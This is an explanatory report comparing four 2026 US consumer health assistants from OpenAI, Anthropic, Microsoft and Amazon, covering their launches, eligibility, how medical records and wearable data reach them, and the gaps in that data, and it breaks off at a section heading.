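# ChatGPT Health and the 2026 consumer health assistants from Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic

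## What the four health assistants are and how they arrived in 2026

A consumer health assistant is a chatbot, or a part of one, that answers questions about a person's own health and can draw on that person's medical data. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft began offering such assistants to people in the United States. People had long described their symptoms to chatbots and uploaded their test results, and Axios observed in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that OpenAI's new feature formalised what many users already did. Earlier chatbots had only what the user typed or uploaded, but the new assistants could, with the user's permission, fetch medical history, laboratory results and readings from a watch or phone.

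Much of that history sits in electronic health records (EHRs), the digital charts that clinics and hospitals keep on patients, with diagnoses, medicines, test results and visit notes. A person who has seen doctors in several places may have several incomplete charts. "Connected data" means the records, lab results and device readings that a user has allowed an assistant to access, as opposed to what the user types or uploads. It can include a diagnosis that the user forgot to mention, but it can also mislead, since a chart may still list a medicine that the patient stopped taking last year.

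Triage means deciding how soon and where a person needs care, from rest at home to the emergency department. Nurses do it by phone and at hospital front desks, and a chatbot does something similar whenever it tells a user that a symptom can wait. Escalation means telling the user to seek professional or emergency care, or handing the conversation to a clinician.

### The four products

ChatGPT Health is a feature of a general chatbot. In January, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) described a dedicated space within ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness apps, then ask how their cholesterol was trending or what to raise at their next appointment. In July, OpenAI launched a revised version called Health in ChatGPT. Users still connect and manage their data in a Health section, but with their permission ChatGPT can now use the data in any conversation. *Launching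 Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user with a dietary restriction on file who wants help choosing a restaurant.

Anthropic has a lighter offering, a set of optional connectors that link its chatbot Claude to outside sources of data, available to paying subscribers in the US. Once a subscriber has connected records, lab tests or phone health data, Claude can summarise their medical history, explain a test result or look for patterns in fitness readings. Anthropic announced these connectors together with Claude for Healthcare, a set of tools for hospitals, insurers and health companies, which has caused some confusion. The Next Web article *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* listed Claude for Healthcare as the counterpart of ChatGPT Health and Copilot Health, but the proper counterpart is the set of connectors, because they are for individuals.

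Amazon built its assistant, Health AI, onto its existing health care business, which includes Amazon Pharmacy and One Medical, a chain of primary care clinics. Health AI explains lab results and answers questions about symptoms as the other assistants do, but it can also book an appointment, send a prescription renewal request to a One Medical clinician, or connect the user with one by message or video. Amazon had tested it with selected One Medical members since early 2025, so it has been in use the longest of the four. It also has the most direct commercial use for its maker, because a conversation can lead to a paid visit, a prescription filled at Amazon Pharmacy or, if the user asks for product suggestions, a purchase from the Amazon store.

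Copilot Health is a separate space inside Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot. Users can bring together records, wearable data and a short profile of their health and goals, and search a directory for doctors who take their insurance. Microsoft keeps the space's conversations and data apart from the rest of Copilot, much as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Health before July. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) presented the product as a step towards "medical superintelligence", meaning health AI with the breadth of a general physician and the depth of a specialist. That is an ambition for later versions, while the announced product organises users' data, answers questions about it and helps them prepare for appointments.

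### The order of the launches

| Date in 2026 | Company | What opened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | OpenAI | Waitlist for ChatGPT Health |
| 11 January | Anthropic | Claude health connectors, in beta |
| By 23 January | Amazon | Health AI for all One Medical members, in the One Medical app |
| 10 March | Amazon | Health AI on Amazon.com and in the Amazon app, in stages |
| 12 March | Microsoft | Waitlist for Copilot Health |
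| 29 May | Microsoft | Preview of Copilot Health for Microsoft 365 subscribers |
| 23 July | OpenAI | Health in ChatGPT for US adults, on the web and iOS |
| 19 November | OpenAI | Extension of Health to Android, the desktop app and Dots, OpenAI's proactive assistant |

On most of these dates, the assistants opened to only some users. In January OpenAI expected to make ChatGPT Health available to all users on the web and iOS "in the coming weeks". An Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado still described a waiting list after that, and the wider launch took six and a half months and covered only the United States. Microsoft moved from a waitlist to a preview in eleven weeks. Microsoft's *Copilot Health* (2026) reports that thousands of people had helped to build and test the product by then.

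Amazon released its assistant, Health AI, in two steps. It was open to One Medical members by 23 January (Digital Commerce 360, 2026), and Amazon began bringing it to its main shopping site on 10 March (The Next Web, 2026). The second step extended its reach more, because Amazon dropped the One Medical membership requirement and aimed to offer the assistant to all its US customers.

Press accounts disagree on how much of OpenAI's November release was new. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, wrote that Health had until then run only on iPhone, iPad and the web, which fits OpenAI's July announcement. But Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT could soon turn your Android health data into something you can actually use*, had reported at the start of November that the feature was already widely available on Android and lacked only a link to Google's health data. On either account, November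 was when Android owners could first let ChatGPT use the readings that their phones and watches collect, as iPhone owners had been able to do since the summer.

### Why the companies moved

OpenAI justified ChatGPT Health by saying that its users were already asking health questions. In January the company estimated, from its own analysis of de-identified conversations, that over 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. In July it put the number at more than 300 million, a rise of about 30% in half a year. OpenAI did not give a total user count with the July figure, so the rise may only reflect growth in ChatGPT's user base.

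A few days before the January launch, OpenAI published *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), a longer account of this demand that ties it to the failings of American health care. Users sent between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance. Users in "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, sent more than 580,000 messages a week about health care. Seven in ten health conversations took place outside clinic hours.

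The last figure, 70% of conversations outside clinic hours, does not by itself show that people turn to ChatGPT because the clinic is shut. OpenAI defined clinic hours as 8am to 5pm, or nine hours in 24, so 62.5% of conversations would fall outside them if messages were spread evenly around the clock. The true excess is probably larger than the gap between 62.5% and 70%, because people sleep for part of that time.

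*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), published by Microsoft, gives more detail on what people ask. It covers a random sample of over 500,000 health conversations with Copilot from January 2026, excluding business and school accounts. About 22% came from the United States. Software removed names and other identifying details, and a language model briefly summarised each conversation. A classifier then assigned each conversation to a category from a list written by Microsoft's clinician scientists, and clinical scientists labelled a sample by hand to check the classifier.

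General information, such as how a drug works or what causes a disease, accounted for about 40% of the conversations. Nearly one in five dealt with particular symptoms, test results or conditions. The paper treats this as a lower bound, which is reasonable because someone who asks in general terms about a treatment may well be taking it. One in seven of the conversations about symptoms and conditions concerned someone other than the user, often a child, parent or partner. Connected data is a poor fit for these questions, because the records in an account normally belong to the account holder and not to the patient.

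The timing data are also more informative than OpenAI's, because they show how the mix of questions shifts over the day. *Health Check*, a summary of the same research by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, reports that emotional wellbeing made up 3.4% of health queries in the morning and daytime, 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night. Questions about symptoms also took a larger share at night. A general rise in chatbot use after work would not by itself produce that pattern. Closed clinics are only one possible cause, because, as *Health Check* acknowledges, people may also have more time to worry in the evening.

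There is less evidence that people want to connect their medical records. Explaining a lab result is a standard example in the companies' launch announcements. In the Copilot sample, however, questions about symptoms and test results made up 10.9% of health conversations, and requests to explain lab or imaging results made up 12.8% of those, or about 1.4% of all health conversations. Access to records might also improve answers to other questions, especially those about medicines, and people may ask more about their results once they no longer have to upload them. Still, the study establishes only that people want to talk to a chatbot about health, which doesn't mean they want to hand over their records.

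The study is also Microsoft's research on its own product. All five people who signed the Copilot Health announcement co-wrote the study, and the preprint is dated three days before the waitlist opened. Costa-Gomes and colleagues published the work in *Nature Health* in April. They acknowledge that they could see what people asked but not what happened to them afterwards.

Anthropic and Amazon offered no comparable counts when they launched. Amazon pointed to the millions of customers who search its store each day for health products and services, and to patients who put off care because of cost and confusion. Rivalry presumably also played a part in the launches. Three of the four companies made their first move within about two weeks in January. Microsoft followed in March, and Fortune (2026) described its launch as direct competition with OpenAI and Anthropic.

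### What the "40 million a day" figure counts

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* reports that over 40 million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users worldwide asked something about health care on a given day. Press coverage from early 2026 often misreports this as the number of people using ChatGPT Health each day. Axios first reported the figure on 5 January, in *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), two days before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. OpenAI at first offered the new product only to a waitlist and what it called "a small group of early users".

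The mistake spread with a study of ChatGPT Health's triage advice, published in February by a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. The accompanying press release, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, said OpenAI had reported about 40 million daily users of "the tool" within weeks of its release. That figure was for ordinary ChatGPT, and OpenAI reported it before ChatGPT Health was released. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, repeated the claim and added two more figures that also describe ordinary ChatGPT in OpenAI's report: the seven in ten conversations outside clinic hours and the 580,000 messages from hospital deserts. TechTarget reported the 40 million figure correctly in *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. Becker's Hospital Review, in *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, presented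 the worldwide count as an American one, perhaps because the subtitle of OpenAI's report is about Americans.

Microsoft says it handles over 50 million health questions a day. The figure counts questions rather than people and covers both Copilot and the search engine Bing, although Fortune attributed all of the questions to Copilot.

The error about ChatGPT Health matters for judging risk. Before July, a fault specific to ChatGPT Health could have reached only its test group, whose size OpenAI didn't give in either launch announcement, whereas a fault in how ordinary ChatGPT answers medical questions could have reached tens of millions of people a day, most of whom had connected no records.

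## Who can use each assistant

All four companies offer their health assistants only in the United States. Only Anthropic and Microsoft require a paid subscription. OpenAI excluded teenagers at the July launch but has since let them in. Terms have changed during the year, so the last column of the table gives the date of each set of terms.

| Assistant | Who is eligible | Plan needed | Devices | Terms as of |
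|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Adults and eligible teenagers in the US | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus or Pro | Web, iOS, Android, desktop app | December 2026 |
| Copilot Health (preview) | US residents aged 18 and over | Microsoft 365 Personal, Family or Premium | Web, Windows, iOS | August 2026 |
| Claude health connectors (beta) | Subscribers in the US | Claude Pro or Max | iOS and Android apps for phone health data | January 2026 |
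| Health AI | Amazon customers in the US | None | Amazon.com, Amazon app, One Medical app | March 2026 |

### Plans and prices

OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* lists all four personal plans as eligible for ChatGPT Health. It does not list the accounts that employers and schools provide, so someone who has ChatGPT only through work would also need a personal account.

The page makes no distinction between plans in what users can connect, but the model that processes the data depends on the plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus and Pro subscribers have had GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats since October, while Free users and subscribers to Go, which is also a paid plan, have had GPT-6 Luna. In July OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol, the Sol model at the time, its strongest yet for health. Users with the same blood test on file may therefore get different explanations of it, depending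 on their plan.

Free and Go users have had unlimited text chats since August, subject to checks for abuse, but OpenAI still limits their file and image uploads. The limit matters most to people who haven't connected their medical records, because they have to upload or type out a lab report before ChatGPT can explain it. Adults on these two plans may also see ads, according to OpenAI's comparison of adult and teen accounts, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*.

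ChatGPT Pro costs $100, $200 or $500 a month, depending on the version. The more expensive versions mainly provide more use of OpenAI's work and coding agents, which helps little with health questions.

Microsoft ties Copilot Health to Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. *About Copilot Health* tells subscribers to sign in with the account they used to buy the subscription. Read literally, this excludes relatives who share a Family plan but did not pay for it, although Microsoft does not say so outright.

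Anthropic lets only Pro and Max subscribers in the US link their personal health data to Claude. The terms are easy to misread because Anthropic announced its consumer and professional tools together, and ended the announcement by making the new connectors available to all Claude subscribers, including those on team and enterprise plans.

Amazon's assistant has the loosest eligibility rule, since customers need neither Prime nor a One Medical membership. Prime affects only the price of consulting a clinician. In March, however, customers still had to join a waitlist, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*.

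### Devices and languages

In the early months of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* described Android support as "coming soon", but OpenAI did not begin releasing it until November. According to the company's help page, some Android and desktop users may still not have ChatGPT Health.

In January, Anthropic announced links to Apple Health, which gathers readings from fitness apps and watches on an iPhone, and to Health Connect, the Android equivalent. MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* reported the iPhone link two weeks after OpenAI had announced its own. For most of 2026, Android owners could have a chatbot read data directly from their phones by paying for Claude, while ChatGPT did not offer this even to paying users.

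Copilot Health had no Android version in August, when Microsoft said it was working on one. Android users with an eligible subscription could still use the website or the Windows app.

Users can open ChatGPT Health in a browser or the desktop app, but they need an iPhone to connect Apple Health and an Android device to connect Health Connect. Using ChatGPT Health through the Dots assistant requires a plan that includes Dots.

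The companies have said less about language. Microsoft is working on additional languages for Copilot Health, while OpenAI's help page lists no language requirement for ChatGPT Health. A language requirement would matter for both reading records and explaining them, because someone who chats with ChatGPT in Spanish may have records in English.

### Teenagers and children

OpenAI limited Health to users aged 18 and over when it launched the feature in July. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, Health is now on by default for eligible teenagers, and a parent with a linked account can turn it off.

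Teen accounts cover ages 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the company places users in the teen version if they give an age in that range or if its software estimates that they are under 18. This August announcement does not mention Health, and the release notes up to the end of October do not record its extension to teenagers. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* mentions teen accounts but lists only the web and iOS, so the extension came before the Android release.

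When a parent turns Health off, OpenAI disconnects the teenager's data sources and deletes the synced data. Existing chats remain, and the teenager can still ask ChatGPT general health questions. The parent cannot see the teenager's conversations or connected data, whether Health is on or off.

A parent's block on Health works only while the two accounts are linked, and the teenager can unlink them at any time. OpenAI then notifies the parent, but the block ends and the teenager can set up Health again. A teenager who never linked an account to a parent's has no such block.

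Hospitals and clinics may have stricter rules for teenagers. Connecting medical records requires an account with the care provider, and some providers either do not support teen access or want a parent's permission first. A 15-year-old might therefore be able to connect step counts and sleep data but not a medical chart.

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute has called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company can offer them a safe version. The institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October, and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parental alert arrived. The assessment concerns the teen version as a whole, not connected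 health data, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on parental controls to make Health safe for teenagers.

The rules don't cover younger children, and parents cannot simply connect a child's chart to their own account. For another person's information, OpenAI advises using a separate account, or a separate project that has its own memory and works from uploaded files. A parent with a toddler's test results, or a daughter managing her father's medicines, must therefore rely mostly on uploading documents.

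### People outside the United States

OpenAI's January test was open to users in more countries than the product is now. Users of the personal plans could join the waitlist in any country where OpenAI offers ChatGPT, except in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The link to medical records was already limited to US users over 18. When OpenAI launched the product in July, it limited the whole feature to the United States.

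Axios attributed the European exclusions to local regulations that require extra compliance measures. Data protection law is the most likely obstacle, because it gives health data special protection in all three places. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Axios that the United States has no general-purpose privacy law.

OpenAI has held other features back from the same countries, sometimes only briefly. Computer History, which records a user's activity on a Mac, launched elsewhere on 13 August and became available in those countries a week later. Health has been unavailable there all year, which suggests a larger obstacle than the usual delay.

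Canadians and Australians are also left out, which European regulation cannot explain. A more plausible reason is that the assistants' connections to medical records don't work with other countries' health systems. OpenAI connects to US hospital systems, Microsoft's record search covers US providers, and Amazon draws on health information exchanges, the networks through which care providers in a state or region share charts. Without those records, a foreign launch would offer little beyond the chatbot and the user's fitness data.

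Microsoft says it is working on more regions. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reported in mid-November that OpenAI had given no timeline for other countries.

### How many people ask, and how many connect

OpenAI's count of more than 300 million people a week covers anyone who asks ChatGPT a health question, including people in countries where ChatGPT Health is unavailable. OpenAI has not announced how many people have connected their data.

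Among people with access to the January version of ChatGPT Health, more than 70% of health conversations took place in ordinary chats, outside the dedicated health space. OpenAI cited this as a reason for making connected data available throughout ChatGPT.

The second percentage dates from September, when OpenAI reported that more than 70% of Health users had chosen to let ChatGPT use their connected data without asking each time. This is evidence of trust only among people who had already decided to use Health. Later figures will not be comparable, because OpenAI made that setting the default for new connections at the same time, so users who never open the settings will now count as allowing access.

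Amazon's disclosure is also hard to convert into a number of users. In March Andrew Diamond, One Medical's chief medical officer, told Fierce Healthcare that Amazon had "many hundreds of thousands of interactions under our belt". That total included simulated conversations as well as members' own, and one member may account for many of them.

EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI* cites two surveys from 2026 without giving the sample size or question wording for either, which makes the results hard to judge. In EMARKETER's own US survey from January, 84% of consumers who used AI for health information used ChatGPT, and 49% used Google's Gemini. These figures cover only people who already ask AI about health, so they do not show how many US adults do so.

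The other survey, which the medical practice software company Tebra ran in April, measured sharing more directly. Among people who used ChatGPT for health, 34% had never uploaded health information, 17% had uploaded blood test results and 11% had uploaded prescriptions. EMARKETER took this as a sign that linking records may catch on more slowly than asking general questions.

The figures only partly support that reading. If 34% had never uploaded anything, about two-thirds had uploaded something, so respondents do not seem generally reluctant. But at most 28% of respondents had uploaded blood tests or prescriptions. The other uploaders may have shared other material, such as photographs or fitness data, or counted typed symptoms as an upload. It is impossible to tell without the wording of the question. Uploading one blood test is also a smaller step than giving a company continuing access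 to a medical chart.

EMARKETER also argues that consumers trust care providers more than technology companies. Figures from the research firm Forrester, which Fierce Healthcare published in March without a sample size, offer mixed support for that claim. When Forrester asked consumers whether they would trust an AI tool for initial guidance on symptoms or care needs, only 26% said they would trust one from their own care provider and 28% a public one, so the provider's name made almost no difference.

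Whether the tool came from a provider or was public made slightly more difference when Forrester asked about comfort with using AI to decide whether to seek care. Among Generation Z, 51% were comfortable using a provider's tool for this and 46% a public one. But both questions are about taking advice from an AI tool, which someone may be willing to do without letting it see their medical records.

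## How records, lab results and wearable data reach each assistant

People rarely have their medical history to hand. Hospitals, clinics and laboratories keep it in separate systems, and an assistant has to get it from them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft use record aggregators, companies that find a person's records across care providers and pass them on with that person's consent. Amazon relies on health information exchanges and its own clinics' charts.

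### The path of a record

The user first chooses a source in the assistant's settings and agrees to share data from it. Patients in the United States can send their records to an app because they have a legal right to their own health information. According to *Individual Access Services*, a guide from the national record-sharing network eHealth Exchange, the right comes from HIPAA, the health privacy law, and a later federal rule extended it to electronic access. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records*, Kristen Valdes, chief executive of the aggregator b.well, also cited the rules against "information blocking", which bar care providers from unreasonably withholding electronic records.

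Next the user proves who they are. One way is to sign in to a provider's patient portal, the website where patients read their results and messages, and approve the app's request. The portal then gives the app a digital key to the patient's chart at that provider. A patient with four providers has to do this four times and remember four passwords.

Alternatively, patients can verify their identity once, after which an app can search many providers together. The aggregator HealthEx, which serves both Claude and Copilot Health, built its identity check with CLEAR, best known for verifying travellers' identities at airports. Fierce Healthcare reported that the check was meant to spare patients multiple portal logins.

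With portal logins, patients have to find their own records, and they may have forgotten the clinic that ran a blood test three years ago. After an identity check, an aggregator can instead search for records through a state or regional exchange, or through TEFCA, the federal framework that links such networks. Patients cannot query these networks themselves and have to go through an app or company that acts as an "individual access services" provider. HealthEx holds that role under TEFCA, according to Jasmine Pennic (2026), in *HealthEx Launches Health Record Connector for Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*.

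The United States has no national patient number, so a query lists the patient's name, date of birth, address and similar details, and each provider's system looks for a matching chart. If a patient has changed their surname or moved, a hospital that has their records may not find them.

The data then travels to the aggregator or the assistant, ideally in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that breaks a chart into small units called resources. Each diagnosis, prescription and lab result is a separate resource, and a lab result includes a code for the test, a value, a unit and a date. Hospitals provide these resources through patient-access interfaces, which are web addresses where an approved app can request, for example, all of a patient's lab results since 2024.

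Because FHIR gives each test a code, software can match results from two hospitals even if one calls the test "HbA1c" and the other "glycated haemoglobin". The format helps less with visit notes, which are mostly free text, and with scanned letters. Exchange networks still send a good deal of patient history as whole summary documents, which an aggregator has to break up before it can combine them with FHIR data.

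Wearable data takes a much shorter route. A watch or ring sends its readings to its maker's app, which can copy them into Apple Health on an iPhone or Health Connect on an Android phone, where the assistant reads them. The user has to allow the maker's app to share the data and the assistant to read it, and can usually choose which categories to share. Someone who has connected Apple Health to the assistant but finds no sleep data may not have allowed the maker's app to share it.

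### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI lets users connect supported US provider portals, One Medical, Apple Health, Health Connect and Function Health, a company that sells lab tests to its members. The portals can supply medical records, lab results and prescription information, according to OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026).

To add a hospital, the user searches for it by name, signs in to its portal and consents. Users whose provider is missing can ask OpenAI's support team to add it. ChatGPT may also suggest a connection during a conversation, for instance when someone asks about a recent One Medical visit but hasn't linked that account.

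It is unclear which company now transmits hospital records to ChatGPT Health. In January, OpenAI named b.well as its partner for access to US care providers, and b.well (2026) announced the same day that OpenAI had chosen it to provide the infrastructure for connecting medical records. OpenAI did not mention b.well or any other aggregator in its June privacy notice, its July launch announcement or its current help page.

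b.well may still supply the connection under OpenAI's own branding, as infrastructure companies often do. OpenAI has also gained some expertise of its own, since in January it bought Torch, a startup that combined lab results, medications and recordings of doctor visits. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported the purchase. In the same article, OpenAI executives said that the supported records included those from hospital systems on Epic and Oracle Health, two of the largest suppliers of EHR software. They did not say how many hospitals this covered, so ChatGPT's reach is harder to judge than that of Claude or Copilot Health.

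OpenAI has cut its list of partner apps since January, when it included Apple Health, Function, MyFitnessPal, Weight Watchers, AllTrails, Instacart and Peloton. Only Apple Health and Function remain as direct sources for ChatGPT Health. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the company was starting with the sources that gave the clearest and most widely useful health information.

ChatGPT Health now receives data from MyFitnessPal (a food diary app), Strava, and Oura, WHOOP and Garmin devices only through Apple Health. For Android, Faisal lists Garmin, Oura and WHOOP among the devices that work through Health Connect, which can also pass on some medical records.

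The change matters less for the other January partners, because most of them were not meant to supply health data. OpenAI said Peloton would suggest workout classes, AllTrails would help users find hikes and Instacart would turn meal plans into shopping lists. Peloton workouts can still reach ChatGPT if the user's Peloton app shares them with Apple Health. According to the spokesperson, users can also combine their health data with other ChatGPT apps in a conversation, so they can still get a shopping list based on a diabetic meal plan wherever the grocery app is available.

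### Claude

Anthropic's Claude can connect to HealthEx for medical records, Function for lab tests, and Apple Health and Health Connect for phone data. HealthEx covers more than 50,000 provider organisations, according to HIT Consultant's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude* (2026).

The Function link is useful to people who pay for their own tests, because a hospital chart may not include results from a private lab. In August, Function launched a new connector for ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity. *Function Launches Health Data Connector for ChatGPT, Claude, and Perplexity* (Fred Pennic, 2026) reports that the connector gives members access to more than 160 lab results and to clinicians' notes.

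In January, HealthEx's search required more from the user than a single identity check. Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare* (2026) describes three steps: the user turns on the HealthEx connector in Claude, verifies their identity and then connects their patient portal logins. In its announcement, reproduced in Santelog's *HealthEx Partners with Anthropic*, HealthEx also includes portal logins and promises that setup takes minutes.

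An early user, evestel, had a worse experience, and complained in *Claude Healthcare quick impressions* of a "15-Click" nightmare with forgotten passwords and old record systems. This is one person's account of the first days of a beta, but the complaint is believable because patients have to handle the portal logins themselves. HealthEx has since automated more of the process. In July, HIT Consultant reported that HealthEx could pull records from across the country once it had verified a person's identity to a federal standard called IAL2. That article was about HealthEx's own app, HealthEx Wallet, and Claude subscribers may not have the same setup.

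### Copilot Health

Microsoft also uses HealthEx, and offers an automatic search, which follows an identity check, and a manual search by organisation name. Both cover the same network of more than 50,000 US provider organisations. The manual search can therefore find a clinic that the automatic search missed, perhaps because of an old address, but not one outside the HealthEx network.

Users can also connect wearables, including through Apple Health. Microsoft named Function as a source of lab results at launch, but the product's help page lists only health records and wearables. Function members may want to check that the connection is available before they subscribe to Microsoft 365 for it.

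Microsoft and Anthropic both depend on HealthEx, so a patient whose hospital is missing from Copilot Health will probably not find it in Claude, or in Meta's assistant Muse, which HealthEx began to supply in September. ChatGPT is a better alternative, because OpenAI's list may include the hospital's portal.

### Health AI

Amazon's assistant gets medical records through state health information exchanges, according to Fierce Healthcare, and can review a user's diagnoses, medications and history before it answers. Patients do not need to sign in to each hospital's portal. Coverage depends on where the patient lives, because some exchanges include most of a state's hospitals while others have far fewer members and less complete data.

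For One Medical patients, Amazon also has the clinic's own chart, which can show care that a doctor ordered but the patient never received. Prakash Bulusu, the chief technology officer of Amazon Health Services, wrote that Health AI identified in its first session that he had never had the blood tests that went with a physical examination months earlier. He then booked the appointment. Bulusu was promoting his own product, but this is a plausible strength of a built-in chart, because lab results from an outside source would show only the tests that took place.

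ChatGPT users can also connect a One Medical account. One Medical patients can therefore choose OpenAI's assistant over Amazon's and still give it the clinic's records of their medications, conditions and lab results.

| Source | ChatGPT Health | Claude health connectors | Copilot Health | Health AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and clinic records | Supported provider portals (through b.well in January, unconfirmed since July) | HealthEx | HealthEx | State health information exchanges |
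| One Medical charts | Direct connection | No separate connector | No separate connector | Built in |
| Function lab results | Yes | Yes | Announced at launch, not on the help page | Not stated |
| Apple Health | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Health Connect | Since November | Yes | No Android app as of August | Not stated |

### Fetching data and keeping a copy

After a user connects a source, an assistant can either keep a synced copy of the data or fetch what it needs for each question. ChatGPT keeps a copy and uses it when a question requires it. The first sync takes a few minutes, or longer for a large history.

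Claude fetches records from HealthEx through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed for connecting AI models to outside data. HealthEx first combines the person's charts into a single record. It also runs an MCP server, a program that accepts a fixed set of requests from Claude, such as for medications or lab results. When a subscriber asks a question, Claude requests the categories most likely to be relevant. The server returns matching entries from the categories the subscriber has agreed to share, and Claude reads them as part of the conversation.

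If a subscriber asks whether a new painkiller is safe with their other medicines, Claude could request their medication and allergy lists without also retrieving ten years of visit notes. This exposes less private information and gives the model less irrelevant text to read.

The drawback is that Claude has to decide what is relevant before reading the record. A visit note might mention that the patient once had a stomach ulcer, which matters for many painkillers, but Claude would miss this if it requested only medications and allergies. Anthropic has not published figures on how often Claude misses something important this way.

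Keeping a copy does not remove the problem, because OpenAI says ChatGPT uses "relevant" information from the synced data, which implies that it too selects what to use. The more certain benefits of a copy are that ChatGPT can chart a user's results over time and alert the user when a new record arrives. But a copy can become outdated. OpenAI advises users with missing data to press "Sync now" if that option is available, or to sign in again if the provider's permission has expired.

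HealthEx also has to collect a new result from the hospital before Claude can fetch it, so Claude's data may not be more up to date.

Copilot Health is closer to Claude in this respect. Microsoft does not store connected records or wearable data in Copilot Health. The assistant reads them during a conversation or when it prepares the personal observations on the user's home page. Those observations can include sleep trends, so an assistant can find patterns without keeping a copy of the data. Microsoft does keep the conversations, including any details from records that appear in them.

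### An example with three blood sugar results

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects a person's average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. US doctors generally regard a result below 5.7% as normal, 5.7% to 6.4% as prediabetes, and 6.5% or more as a sign of diabetes.

An imaginary patient has three results. A large hospital measured 5.6% in March 2024. A small hospital in the same state measured 6.3% in June 2025. The patient then changed their diet, and a Function test in September 2026 came back at 5.9%. The large hospital is in every network and on OpenAI's list. The small one belongs to the state's health information exchange, but HealthEx does not cover it and OpenAI does not support its portal. The patient has connected everything each assistant allows.

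| Assistant | Large hospital, 2024 (5.6%) | Small hospital, 2025 (6.3%) | Function, 2026 (5.9%) | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Available | Missing | Available | A small rise over two and a half years |
| Claude health connectors | Available | Missing | Available | A small rise over two and a half years |
| Copilot Health | Available | Missing | Depends on the Function link | A small rise, or a single normal result |
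| Health AI | Available | Available | Probably missing | A steep rise |

None of the assistants has the data to show that the patient's blood sugar rose almost to the diabetic range and then fell. ChatGPT and Claude could tell the patient that their blood sugar is slowly rising, when it has come down since last year. That might discourage someone whose new diet is working. Health AI would have results showing the worrying rise but not the later fall. Copilot Health without the Function link would have only a normal result that is more than two years old.

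If HealthEx did cover the small hospital, Claude would have access to all three results, though it would still have to request the older ones. Fortune gives "recent lab reports" as an example of a category, and a question about a trend needs more than the latest report. If the hospitals were in different states, Health AI's access would depend on which exchanges Amazon can reach and whether both hospitals take part in them.

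The patient can fill any of these gaps by typing in the missing number, but only if they notice it is missing, and the assistant may be unable to warn them. A year without an HbA1c result looks the same in the data whether the patient skipped the test or had it at a hospital outside the network. A careful assistant would therefore list the results it relies on, with their dates and sources, and ask whether there are any others.

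### Where the data falls short

Missing providers are probably the most serious limitation for people with complicated histories, who tend to have seen the most doctors. Microsoft acknowledges that HealthEx's network does not include every provider. The figure of 50,000 organisations does not measure how much of an average patient's history the network can supply. A network could cover every large hospital in a city and still lack the one specialist who manages a patient's rare disease. None of the four companies has published a figure for how complete its users' connected records are.

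Many wearable trackers turn their readings into a score using a proprietary formula, and OpenAI warns that some of these scores may not transfer through Apple Health. ChatGPT might receive the hours a person slept but not the sleep score shown in their Oura app. It could then describe a night as good when the app rated it poorly, and the user would have no easy way to tell which judgement to believe. Faisal notes that consumer trackers also sometimes misread sleep and heart data.

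Medication lists go out of date even when the connection works, and they usually leave out anything bought without a prescription. An assistant might therefore warn about an interaction with a medicine the patient no longer takes, or miss one with a herbal supplement that no doctor has recorded.

OpenAI tries to deal with this during setup, when ChatGPT asks users to review their conditions and medications, remove what no longer applies and add what is missing. Users can also make corrections later, in the settings or in a conversation. But ChatGPT saves these corrections only in the user's Health profile and cannot change the provider's chart. The hospital will still have the old list at the user's next visit, and so will any other assistant the user connects to the hospital's records.

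## How connected data is used in a conversation

A company can keep connected health records in a separate space that users enter to talk about their health, or let the assistant use them in any chat. A separate space makes it clear when the assistant has access to the records, while access in any chat lets it use them to help with questions people might not think of as medical, such as where to eat. Microsoft chose a separate space, Anthropic made health data available in ordinary chats, and OpenAI switched from the first design to the second in July.

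### OpenAI's separate space

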